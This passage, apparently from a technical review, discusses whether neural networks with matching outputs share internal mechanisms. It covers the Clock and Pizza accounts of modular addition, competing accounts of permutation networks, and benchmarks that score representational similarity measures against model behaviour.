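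The guarantee is weak in practice. It is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, where $M$ is the number of neurons. That limit is 0.25 for two neurons but about 0.00065 for the 768 neurons in the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, which exceeds even the two-neuron limit. The theorem also compares embeddings only after multiplying them by the unembedding differences, which gives the log-ratios of the output probabilities, so the comparison is closer to the outputs than the word "representation" might suggest.

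Larger networks may come closer to meeting such conditions. In simulations with layers of 16 to 256 neurons and up to 20 seeds per width, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar log-probabilities and representations. These were small networks on a two-dimensional task, but the trend agrees with Roeder and colleagues' findings in larger ones.

The linear identifiability results cover only the last hidden layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers as an open problem. Two language models with exactly the same next-token probabilities could therefore have linearly related final embeddings but compute them by different algorithms, without contradicting these theorems.

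## Different algorithms for modular addition and group multiplication

Small networks trained on arithmetic are a good place to look for different algorithms behind the same answers, because their tasks have so few possible inputs that researchers can test all of them. For example, addition modulo 59 takes two whole numbers from 0 to 58, adds them, and subtracts 59 if the total is 59 or more. There are 59 × 59, or 3,481, possible inputs. If two networks answer correctly on all of them, their answers can't diverge on an untested input the way the BERT copies' answers did on HANS.

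### Clock and Pizza

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both begin by placing the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. For addition modulo $p$, the number $a$ goes to the point

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. Consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle when $k=1$ and 17 places apart when $k=17$.

Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023, adds the two angles, much as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network has only the coordinates of the two points, so it has to use trigonometric identities:

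$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

The result is the point for $a+b$. The network then compares this point with the point for each possible answer $c$, which gives the logit

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that seemed to work differently. Their Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding the angles. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 all come to 6. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, at the other end of the same line. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The region closest to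 each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

In coordinates, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double that angle. One way to do so uses the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$. The final logit is then approximately

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

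The Clock algorithm has to multiply its two inputs. The Pizza algorithm needs only additions and absolute values, and a ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values because $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

The extra factor in Pizza's logit is the distance from the midpoint to the centre of the circle, which is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite. For example, in 40 + 11 = 51 modulo 59, with frequency 1, the inputs differ by 29, so the factor is $|\cos(29\pi/59)|$, or about 0.03. The correct answer therefore has a logit of 1 in Clock and about 0.03 in Pizza. The logits of the closest wrong answers, 50 and 52, are lower than that by about 0.006 in Clock but by only 0.00015 in Pizza.

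Pizza still gives the right answer, because the factor shrinks the logits of all the candidates by the same proportion. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, so the factor is never zero, and the two formulas give the same answer to all 3,481 questions. On the 12-hour dial, Pizza would sometimes fail, because the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums differ.

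Trained networks do not have to rely on such small margins because they add up the logits from several circles with different frequencies. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that are 29 apart, Pizza's extra factor is about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39 on these circles, so frequencies 17 and 44 still contribute a usable signal.

### Same answers, different logits

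Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had the usual trainable attention, which determines how much each position in the input takes from the others. Because these amounts depend on the input, attention can in effect multiply one input by another. They fixed the other network's attention at a constant, so it could only add the two inputs before its ReLU layer.

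"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. One of them, gradient symmetry, is based on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input. It compares how a logit responds to small changes in the first input's embedding with how it responds to the same changes in the second's. In Pizza the responses should be the same, because the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings. In Clock they generally differ.

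The other measurement, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the average spread of these logits among questions with the same difference $a-b$, divided by their spread over all questions. A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs largely determines the logit, as expected for the Pizza algorithm.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Trainable attention |
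|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas share a factor, so the Clock formula would explain about 81% of the variance even if the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly. With a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, whereas the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

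These two networks are behaviourally equivalent on every possible input if we compare their top answers, but not if we compare their full lists of logits. They therefore refute the idea that identical answers guarantee a shared mechanism, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, but not the idea that identical logits do. Distance irrelevance is a functional measure, since it can be calculated from the logits without looking inside the network.

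Seeing only a network's logits can also lead someone to mistake it for a Clock. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with constant attention and found that their logits were closer to Clock's than the Pizza formula predicts. They attribute this to additional components at twice each main frequency. Pizza is weak when two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle, but those numbers are close together on a circle with double the frequency, so the additional components can compensate.

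Yip and colleagues also worked out how these networks double the angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the ReLU layer did so by running it on every input, without explaining how. The trained layer has hundreds of neurons, and their combined effect approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

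Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Its input has a phase $\phi$, which sets where the cosine peaks, and its output has a phase of almost exactly $2\phi$. The networks therefore double the angle differently from the short procedure with two absolute values, so even the label "Pizza" doesn't specify every step of the algorithm.

Whether a network learned Clock or Pizza depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks on the same task, blending constant and trainable attention in varying proportions. As the proportion of trainable attention increased, the results changed sharply from mostly Pizza to mostly Clock. In wider networks, this change happened at a higher proportion of trainable attention. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, with some circles working like Clock and others like Pizza.

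Many networks fitted neither the Clock nor the Pizza description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of those for later work. Studies of Clock and Pizza therefore cover only part of the variety among networks that add correctly.

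### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They named it after the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, although several numbers meet each condition alone.

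The original theorem works because 91 is 7 × 13, but 59 is prime and cannot be factored this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate clues instead. A neuron tuned to one frequency responds most strongly to one number and nearly as strongly to its neighbours on that frequency's circle. The table gives the neighbours of 10 for the three frequencies in the example above.

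| Frequency | Step between neighbours | Numbers with the strongest response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 3, 10, 17 |
| 3 | 20 | 49, 10, 30 |
| 44 | 4 | 6, 10, 14 |

Only 10 appears in all three rows. McCracken and colleagues call each such set of neighbours an approximate coset. An exact coset is a set of numbers that share a remainder. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 5, 1 and 4 form a coset because both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The network adds up the evidence from all its frequencies, and the correct answer gets the highest total.

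McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to beat every wrong one by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For addition modulo 59, their formula implies that with four randomly chosen frequencies, the correct answer scores 4 and has at least a 50% chance of beating every wrong answer by more than 0.4. The theorem assumes that each frequency contributes a plain cosine to the logits, without Pizza's extra factor.

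McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with constant and with trainable attention, and simpler networks without attention, each with one to four layers. In nearly all the one-layer networks, most neurons closely matched the theory's "simple neuron", whose input is a cosine in $a$ plus a cosine in $b$ at the same frequency. When neurons were replaced with fitted curves of this kind, the networks often kept 100% accuracy. In deeper transformers, fitting the later layers also required terms that depend directly on $a+b$. When the modulus was 66, which has several divisors, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact cosets.

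The networks still differed greatly in how many frequencies they learned. Those with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned about half the modulus, or 29 frequencies for addition modulo 59. Adding either another layer or trainable embeddings reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

The definition of an approximate coset is very permissive, since the set can extend any number of steps in either direction, even until it includes every number. A cosine at any frequency is positive on some run of neighbours, so any neuron that follows such a cosine will activate on an approximate coset. The testable parts of the theory are that the neurons follow cosines and that a few frequencies suffice, and there is good evidence for both.

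McCracken and colleagues say that the shared solution belongs to Marr's computational level, the level of what a system computes and why. This classification is doubtful, because a table listing the answers for all 3,481 input pairs would also perform addition modulo $n$ and so would be equivalent to the networks at that level. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem excludes such a table, which does not combine evidence from several frequencies. It describes how the networks add, which makes it an algorithm in Marr's sense, though a coarse one. McCracken and colleagues themselves compare it to breadth-first search, an algorithm that programmers can implement in several ways.

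If so, their result is compatible with most of what Zhong and colleagues found, because Clock and Pizza can both combine clues from several frequencies even though the two algorithms use different steps to extract each clue.

### The same shape inside

In December 2025, largely the same group made a stronger claim in a second paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks Zhong and colleagues called Clocks do not work as described, and that the architectures with constant and trainable attention implement the same algorithm.

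Their argument starts from the simple neuron, whose input before ReLU is

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

The phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ produce the strongest response. If both phases equal $\phi$, the expression becomes

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi$$

A layer of such neurons receives only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice Pizza's midpoint. Over all pairs of inputs, these sums form a disc. If the two phases vary independently from neuron to neuron, the layer receives both points separately, and its activations lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each input. Neither the disc nor the torus is the single circle of added angles that Clock requires at this stage.

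Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined two trained networks, one of each kind, that Zhong and colleagues had released. They analysed one group of neurons from each network. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each group, and both groups formed the same kind of disc. A network that kept the two inputs separate until the ReLU layer formed a torus instead, with about 25% of the variation in each of four dimensions.

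They repeated the comparison at scale by training 703 networks of each of four types and recording which pair of numbers each neuron responded to most. They compared the types using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are the same. It was 0.02 to 0.03 between transformers with constant attention and those with trainable attention, and 0.17 to 0.29 between the type that kept its inputs separate and the other three. In further networks with one to three layers, they counted the holes in the shape that the activations formed, which distinguishes a disc (no holes) from a circle (one loop) and a torus (two loops and an enclosed space). The two kinds of transformer again looked nearly identical.

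This is substantial evidence against the earlier account of the first hidden layer in a Clock network. If the layer mostly receives a disc, attention has not done most of the multiplication that was supposed to distinguish Clock from Pizza.

The results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of transformer are overlapping populations of networks, rather than two separate algorithms or a single identical one. The researchers recalculated both of Zhong and colleagues' measurements and found that neither always separates the two kinds. But the discrepancy between the kinds was about 0.78 for gradient symmetry and about 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Their table labels the first figure "very strong", although their text calls the distance between the two kinds small. They also found some neurons with terms that depend directly on $a+b$, but only in the networks with trainable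 attention, where they interpret attention as a weak extra nonlinear step.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' broader claim, that the networks with discs and those with tori also share an algorithm, depends more on how the algorithm is described. They point out that the disc is a linear projection of the torus, and that every network they studied maps two points on a circle to a third. But that map is modular addition in geometric form, so any network that starts with circles and gives correct answers must compute it. The disc also discards information that the torus keeps. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are the same point in the disc but different points on the torus. The researchers themselves say that the architectures reach the result "via different intermediate representations", which is what many people would mean by different algorithms.

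Whether Clock and Pizza networks are "the same" therefore has several answers:

| Description | Are the two kinds of transformer the same? |
|---|---|
| Answers to all 3,481 questions | Yes |
| Several frequencies, each giving a partial clue | Yes, among networks whose neurons follow cosines |
| Shape of the first hidden layer | Mostly, according to the later evidence |
| Dependence of the logits on $a-b$ | Different in the original pair, overlapping in larger samples |
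| Individual frequencies and weights | No, and these also vary between seeds |

### Rival accounts of permutation networks

The dispute over modular addition is about whether two kinds of network share an algorithm. For permutations, researchers trained networks of the same design on the same task but disagreed about which algorithm they had found. Every comparison of mechanisms depends on a correct account of each network, because an error about one can hide a real difference or suggest a false one.

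The task is to combine two rearrangements, or permutations, of five items. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. Permutations form what mathematicians call a group under this combining rule, as do the numbers modulo 59 under addition, but the order matters when combining permutations. With three items, for example, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order.

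Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks turn permutations into matrices. Group theorists use the word "representation" for a way of assigning a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$, so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. An irreducible representation is one that cannot be split into smaller ones. On this account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by

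$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so Clock is a special case.

Their evidence came from both the logits and the hidden layer. In their main network, two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponded to $\rho(ab)$ for the more important of the two raised the loss (a measure of error) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that corresponded to $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ alone did not hurt performance.

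In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment and concluded instead that the neurons sort permutations into cosets. One coset, for example, contains every permutation that puts item 4 first.

Their simplest circuit tracks whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. A neuron receives +1 if the first permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the second. If both permutations are even or both are odd, the inputs cancel, and the combined permutation is even. If the first is even and the second odd, the neuron receives 2 and activates. If the first is odd and the second even, it receives −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so another neuron with the opposite signs has to detect that case.

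Other neurons work similarly with finer cosets. Each effectively tests whether a given item ends up in a given position, and its inputs cancel when it does. With five items and five positions, 25 such tests are enough to identify any permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. More than 99% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and most showed a great deal. They then changed the networks in ways for which their account made definite predictions:

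| Change | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the embeddings of the first and second permutation | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both embeddings | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with lower loss |

The coset account predicts the last result. Under this account, a neuron only has to detect whether its inputs cancel. ReLU loses information by setting negative values to zero, but the absolute value keeps that information, so it should help. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

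Stander and colleagues also proved that counting shared cosets can produce logits that correlate with the matrix scores. The match between the logits and Chughtai and colleagues' formula was therefore real, but it was not evidence for one algorithm over the other. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is just 1 for an even permutation or −1 for an odd one.

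Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that connects the two accounts. For permutations of five items, one irreducible representation acts on four-dimensional space. That space contains five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix $\rho(x)$ simply rearranges them. A neuron's input from the first permutation has the form

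$$b^{\mathsf T}\rho(x)\,a=\big(\rho(x^{-1})\,b\big)^{\mathsf T}a$$

where $b$ is one of the five vectors and $a$ is a fixed vector (no longer an input). Since $\rho(x^{-1})b$ must also be one of the five, the neuron's input can take at most five values. Permutations that send $b$ to the same vector give the same value, and they form a coset. The matrices thus explain where the cosets come from, and the neurons can use them without multiplying two matrices together.

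Chughtai and colleagues correctly found that irreducible representations organize the weights, and that networks trained from different seeds use different ones. Stander and colleagues were also right about the cosets, and their interventions tested the steps more sharply. Neither group explained how the two patterns are related.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Their program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation usually gives a lower guaranteed accuracy. Testing all 14,400 questions would give the exact accuracy, so the explanation is useful only if it makes the proof faster than testing every question.

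For permutations of five items, the proof ran three times as fast as testing every question and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. The other 55% are harder to interpret, because a weak guarantee could mean that those networks work differently or only that the proof method is too loose.

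## Model outputs as ground truth for similarity measures

Researchers could argue in detail about the arithmetic networks because they could read the weights and test every input. For most networks, nobody knows the algorithm, so researchers need something else to check CKA and other similarity measures against, and they often use the networks' outputs.

### Two premises

The argument for using outputs as ground truth has two premises:

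1. If two networks give different outputs, their representations differ.
2. If two networks give similar outputs, their representations are similar.

The first premise is nearly a logical truth, because a network's output depends only on its final activations and its readout. If two networks share a readout and have the same final activations for an input, they must give the same output.

The premise fails without a shared readout, because two networks can then have identical representations but different outputs. Suppose two networks classify whole numbers as odd or even, and each has ten hidden neurons, one for each possible last digit. Their representations are identical, but a faulty weight in the second network's readout makes it call numbers ending in 7 even.

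Separately trained networks almost never have identical readouts, so researchers need comparable ones. If a measure ignores rotations, for example, the second readout should be the first one rotated to match the second representation. Researchers can also discard both readouts and train new ones in the same way on each representation. When they compare an earlier layer, the readout includes every later layer, and any of those layers could cause the outputs to differ.

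The second premise is false in general. Networks A and C give the same outputs, but their representations have a CKA of 0.6. Braun and colleagues found that linear networks can compute the same function while representing inputs with almost arbitrary similarities between them. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even nearly equal output probabilities do not guarantee similar representations.

A common way to score a similarity measure nevertheless assumes both premises. Researchers rank pairs of networks by how much their outputs differ, rank them again by the distance between their representations, and calculate how well the rankings match. With $n$ pairs and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

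$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pair $i$'s positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In a made-up example, two measures are used to compare four networks with a reference network that correctly tells odd numbers from even ones by the last digit. One of the four repeatedly subtracts 2 instead. The other three use the last digit but make errors because their hidden neurons are damaged. The disagreement figures compare each of the four with the reference network on the numbers from 0 to 99.

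| Network | Disagreement | Distance, measure M | Distance, measure N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 2 repeatedly | 0% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Wrong on half the numbers ending in 7 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wrong on all numbers ending in 7 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong on all numbers ending in 3 or 7 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Measure M correctly detects that the subtracting network works differently, and measure N does not. But N has a rank correlation of 1, and M's is −0.2. M scores lower because it detects this internal difference, and the evaluation treats equal outputs as proof that there is none.

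### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) developed this kind of scoring in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* because popular measures gave conflicting results on basic questions, such as whether networks trained from different seeds learn similar representations. They wanted a measure to respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity).

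Specificity in this sense turns the second premise into a requirement. A researcher may want a measure that ignores everything irrelevant to behaviour, and a statement of that aim cannot be false. But a measure that meets the requirement tracks function, and its high score is no evidence that it also tracks mechanism.

Ding and colleagues compared CKA, several versions of CCA, and an older measure called the orthogonal Procrustes distance. Procrustes rotates or reflects one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, and the distance is the squared gap that remains:

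$$d(A,B)=\min_{R^{\mathsf T}R=I}\lVert B-RA\rVert_F^2$$

Here $A$ and $B$ have one column per input, and $R$ is the rotation or reflection. The best version of CCA was projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which weights correlations by their importance to the representation.

The first of two informal tests compared pairs of BERT models pretrained from different seeds, with the expectation that matching layers would be fairly close. According to PWCCA, the two models' seventh layers were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, and could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from the fourth or tenth layer of the same model.

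In the second test, they deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with the ones where activations varied least. They recorded when each measure's distance between the original and reduced representations exceeded its usual distance between seeds. They also trained a probe to classify the sentiment of sentences. The probe was 80% accurate on the full representation, compared with 50% for guessing.

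| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA misses so much because the directions with the most variance dominate it. If a two-dimensional representation has three times the standard deviation in one direction as in the other, deleting the weaker direction lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.994. Plain CCA, averaged over the original two directions, falls from 1 to 0.5, however weak the deleted direction was. CCA can therefore give too much weight to directions that are mostly noise, which may be why it exaggerates the differences between seeds.

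Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitions with rank correlations. In each collection of representations, they used the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. They compared every other representation's distance from the reference with the gap in accuracy between the two. The collections contained 30,480 examples in total. The table gives the Spearman correlations for some of the language models.

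| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Question-answering probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted directions | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on part of HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
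| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was the most consistent measure, although researchers had often overlooked it. The HANS result is the most informative about using outputs as ground truth. Ding and colleagues computed the representations of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies on ordinary sentence pairs, where the copies mostly agreed. The distances between these representations still partly predicted which copies would fail on HANS. If agreement on the ordinary pairs had been the ground truth, detecting this difference would have counted as a mistake. Ding and colleagues concluded that some of the seed sensitivity they had first treated as a fault reflected real differences in function.

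None of the measures did well when the pretraining seed varied too. Ding and colleagues suggest that the networks' accuracies may have varied less than on HANS, or that it may be harder to account for two sources of randomness at once. Another possibility is that separately pretrained networks differ internally in many ways unrelated to antonyms or numbers. A measure that detected all those differences would score poorly, just as one that detected nothing would, so rank correlation can't be used to tell them apart.

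Ding and colleagues expected correlations well below 1, because a measure has to reflect every important difference while each test covers only one skill. They therefore looked for a measure that does well across many tests. Using many tests helps if an internal difference affects at least one of the skills tested, but it cannot help with the last-digit and subtracting networks, whose answers match on every question.

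### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built a larger benchmark, *ReSi*, which applies six tests to 24 similarity measures. It covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

Two of the tests use an approach called grounding by prediction. They compare similarity scores between networks with differences in the networks' accuracy or individual outputs. The ten networks trained on each dataset differ only in their seeds. Differences in individual outputs are measured by both the share of inputs on which the networks' top answers differ and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.

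The other four use grounding by design, where the ground truth comes from how the researchers made the networks or chose the layers:

- **Random labels:** can the measure distinguish networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on partly or wholly random ones?
- **Shortcuts:** can it distinguish networks trained to rely on different features?
- **Augmentation:** can it distinguish networks trained on differing amounts of altered data, such as noisy images?
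- **Layer order:** does it rate nearby layers of a network as more similar than distant ones?

In the shortcut test for images, Klabunde and colleagues added a small coloured dot at a random position in each picture. Each class had its own colour. They trained groups of five networks with different seeds. In one group's training images the dot's colour always matched the class, in another's it matched 75% of the time, and in a third's it was random.

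They then showed all the networks the same test images, with randomly coloured dots, and recorded the activations in the last hidden layer. A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. A score of 1 means the measure ranked every same-group pair above every mixed pair. With three groups of five, a random ranking would score about 0.29, the share of pairs that come from the same group.

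The table compares CKA and Procrustes with Jaccard similarity, which finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network and calculates how much the two sets overlap. The first number in each cell is for BERT on film reviews, and the second is for the image classifier ResNet18. The first two rows are rank correlations, and a higher number means that the measure better reflects the outputs.

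| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Output difference (Jensen–Shannon) | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |

On ResNet18, all three measures perfectly separated the networks by their training on shortcuts but tracked output differences only weakly. The contrast was sharper for RSA, which scored 0.12 on output differences and 1.00 on shortcuts. A researcher who tested only against output differences might have discarded RSA. On BERT, by contrast, CKA tracked output differences moderately well but was only slightly better than guessing on shortcuts.

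The results from the two kinds of grounding are therefore not interchangeable. Some of the gap may reflect how hard the tests are, since networks that differ only in their seeds may have small output differences that are hard to rank, while the shortcut groups were trained very differently. No measure did best overall, and CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

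With grounding by design, the researchers know which features the training data rewarded but not exactly what each network learned, so they checked that the groups also behaved differently. In the shortcut test, networks that relied on the dots lost more accuracy when the colours became random. Klabunde and colleagues left out groups that this check did not clearly separate, including those for which the dot indicated the correct label 25% or 50% of the time. The test therefore shows whether a measure can detect a difference in features that also affects behaviour. It does not include the harder case of networks that behave alike but work differently.

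Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two behaviourally identical models "could still differ in their internal process", which could distort the scores. They argue that the tests still show whether a measure can recover, from the representations alone, the property that defines the groups.

They limited the prediction tests to networks that differ only in their seeds to reduce other confounding factors. This makes the readouts more comparable, as does their use of the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the classifier. The restriction strengthens the first premise more than the second, because the seed alone can change which features a network learns, as Chughtai and colleagues found.

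### Recovering a model from its choices

The second premise can also be tested by starting with a known model and checking whether it can be identified from its behaviour. Avitan and Golan (2025) did this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using 20 image models and a task in which people choose the odd one out of three photographs. The human data came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 images.

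Researchers often fit a network to human judgments before they compare the two. They multiply its activations $X$ by a matrix $W$ of adjustable numbers, then calculate the similarity of every pair of images:

$$S=(XW)(XW)^{\mathsf T}$$

The odd one out should be the image that does not belong to the most similar pair. For images $a$, $b$ and $c$, the model chooses $a$ with probability

$$p(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

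where $T$ controls how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan set $T$ so that the models' choices were about as variable as people's.

After fitting all 20 models to the human data, the study used one model to generate artificial choices. It then fitted every model from scratch to some of those choices and tested which best predicted the rest. Recovery succeeded if the best predictor was the model that had generated the choices. The study ran 600 such simulations for each amount of data.

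With a few thousand choices, recovery succeeded less than 20% of the time. The success rate was below 50% with 100,000 choices, a typical number for a smaller experiment, and below 80% with 4.2 million. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the choices carried a good deal of information about their source. But the errors were systematic, and one model, a version of ResNet-50 that OpenAI trained on images with captions, was often identified as the source when another model had generated the data.

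Giving each model the same number of adjustable parameters did not help. The easier test of whether the winning model had the same type of training objective as the true source did not help either. In an expanded set of 30 models, the types matched only 73.7% of the time, even with the most data.

Much of the problem came from the fitting, which moved all the models' representations towards the one that best matched human choices and so made them harder to tell apart. The models whose representations had to move furthest were especially hard to recover. Less flexible fitting made the true model easier to identify but the predictions less accurate. On the real human data, the most flexible fitting brought several models close to the highest accuracy that the variability of people's choices allows, and none was significantly better than all the rest.

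These results do not show how often recovery would fail on other tasks, or for networks compared without any fitting. They also concern noisy choices, and exact outputs would reveal more. The simulations were easier than real research in one respect, because the true source was always among the candidates. A human brain is not one of the 20 models, so the best-fitting model in a real experiment can at most be the closest of those tested. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images on which the models disagree. HANS also revealed differences between the BERT copies through inputs on which they disagreed.

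### What a representation makes available

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that representational similarity does guarantee functional similarity, although the reverse does not hold. They define both in terms of information. They call two representations, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, functionally similar for a task if knowing both leaves as much uncertainty about the answer $Y$ as knowing either one alone:

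$$H(Y\mid Z_1)=H(Y\mid Z_1,Z_2)=H(Y\mid Z_2)$$

Here $H$ measures the uncertainty about the answer that remains once whatever is after the bar is known. When all three values are equal, neither representation contains any information about the answer that the other lacks. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input $X$ in place of $Y$, so both representations must contain the same information about the input.

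The guarantee holds because the correct answer depends only on the input, so if $Z_2$ adds nothing about the input, it cannot add anything about the answer. The reverse fails because a task may need only part of the input. Suppose one representation of the numbers from 0 to 99 encodes just the last digit, and another encodes both digits. They are functionally similar for telling odd from even, but the second contains more information about the number.

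These definitions ignore how easy the information is to extract. Decimal and base-three numerals contain the same information, yet a reader who sees only the last digit can tell odd from even in decimal and can do hardly better than guess in base three. Almudévar and Ortega therefore also define usable information, which depends on a family of permitted readers:

$$\text{usable information}=L_{\text{without}}-L_{\text{with}}$$

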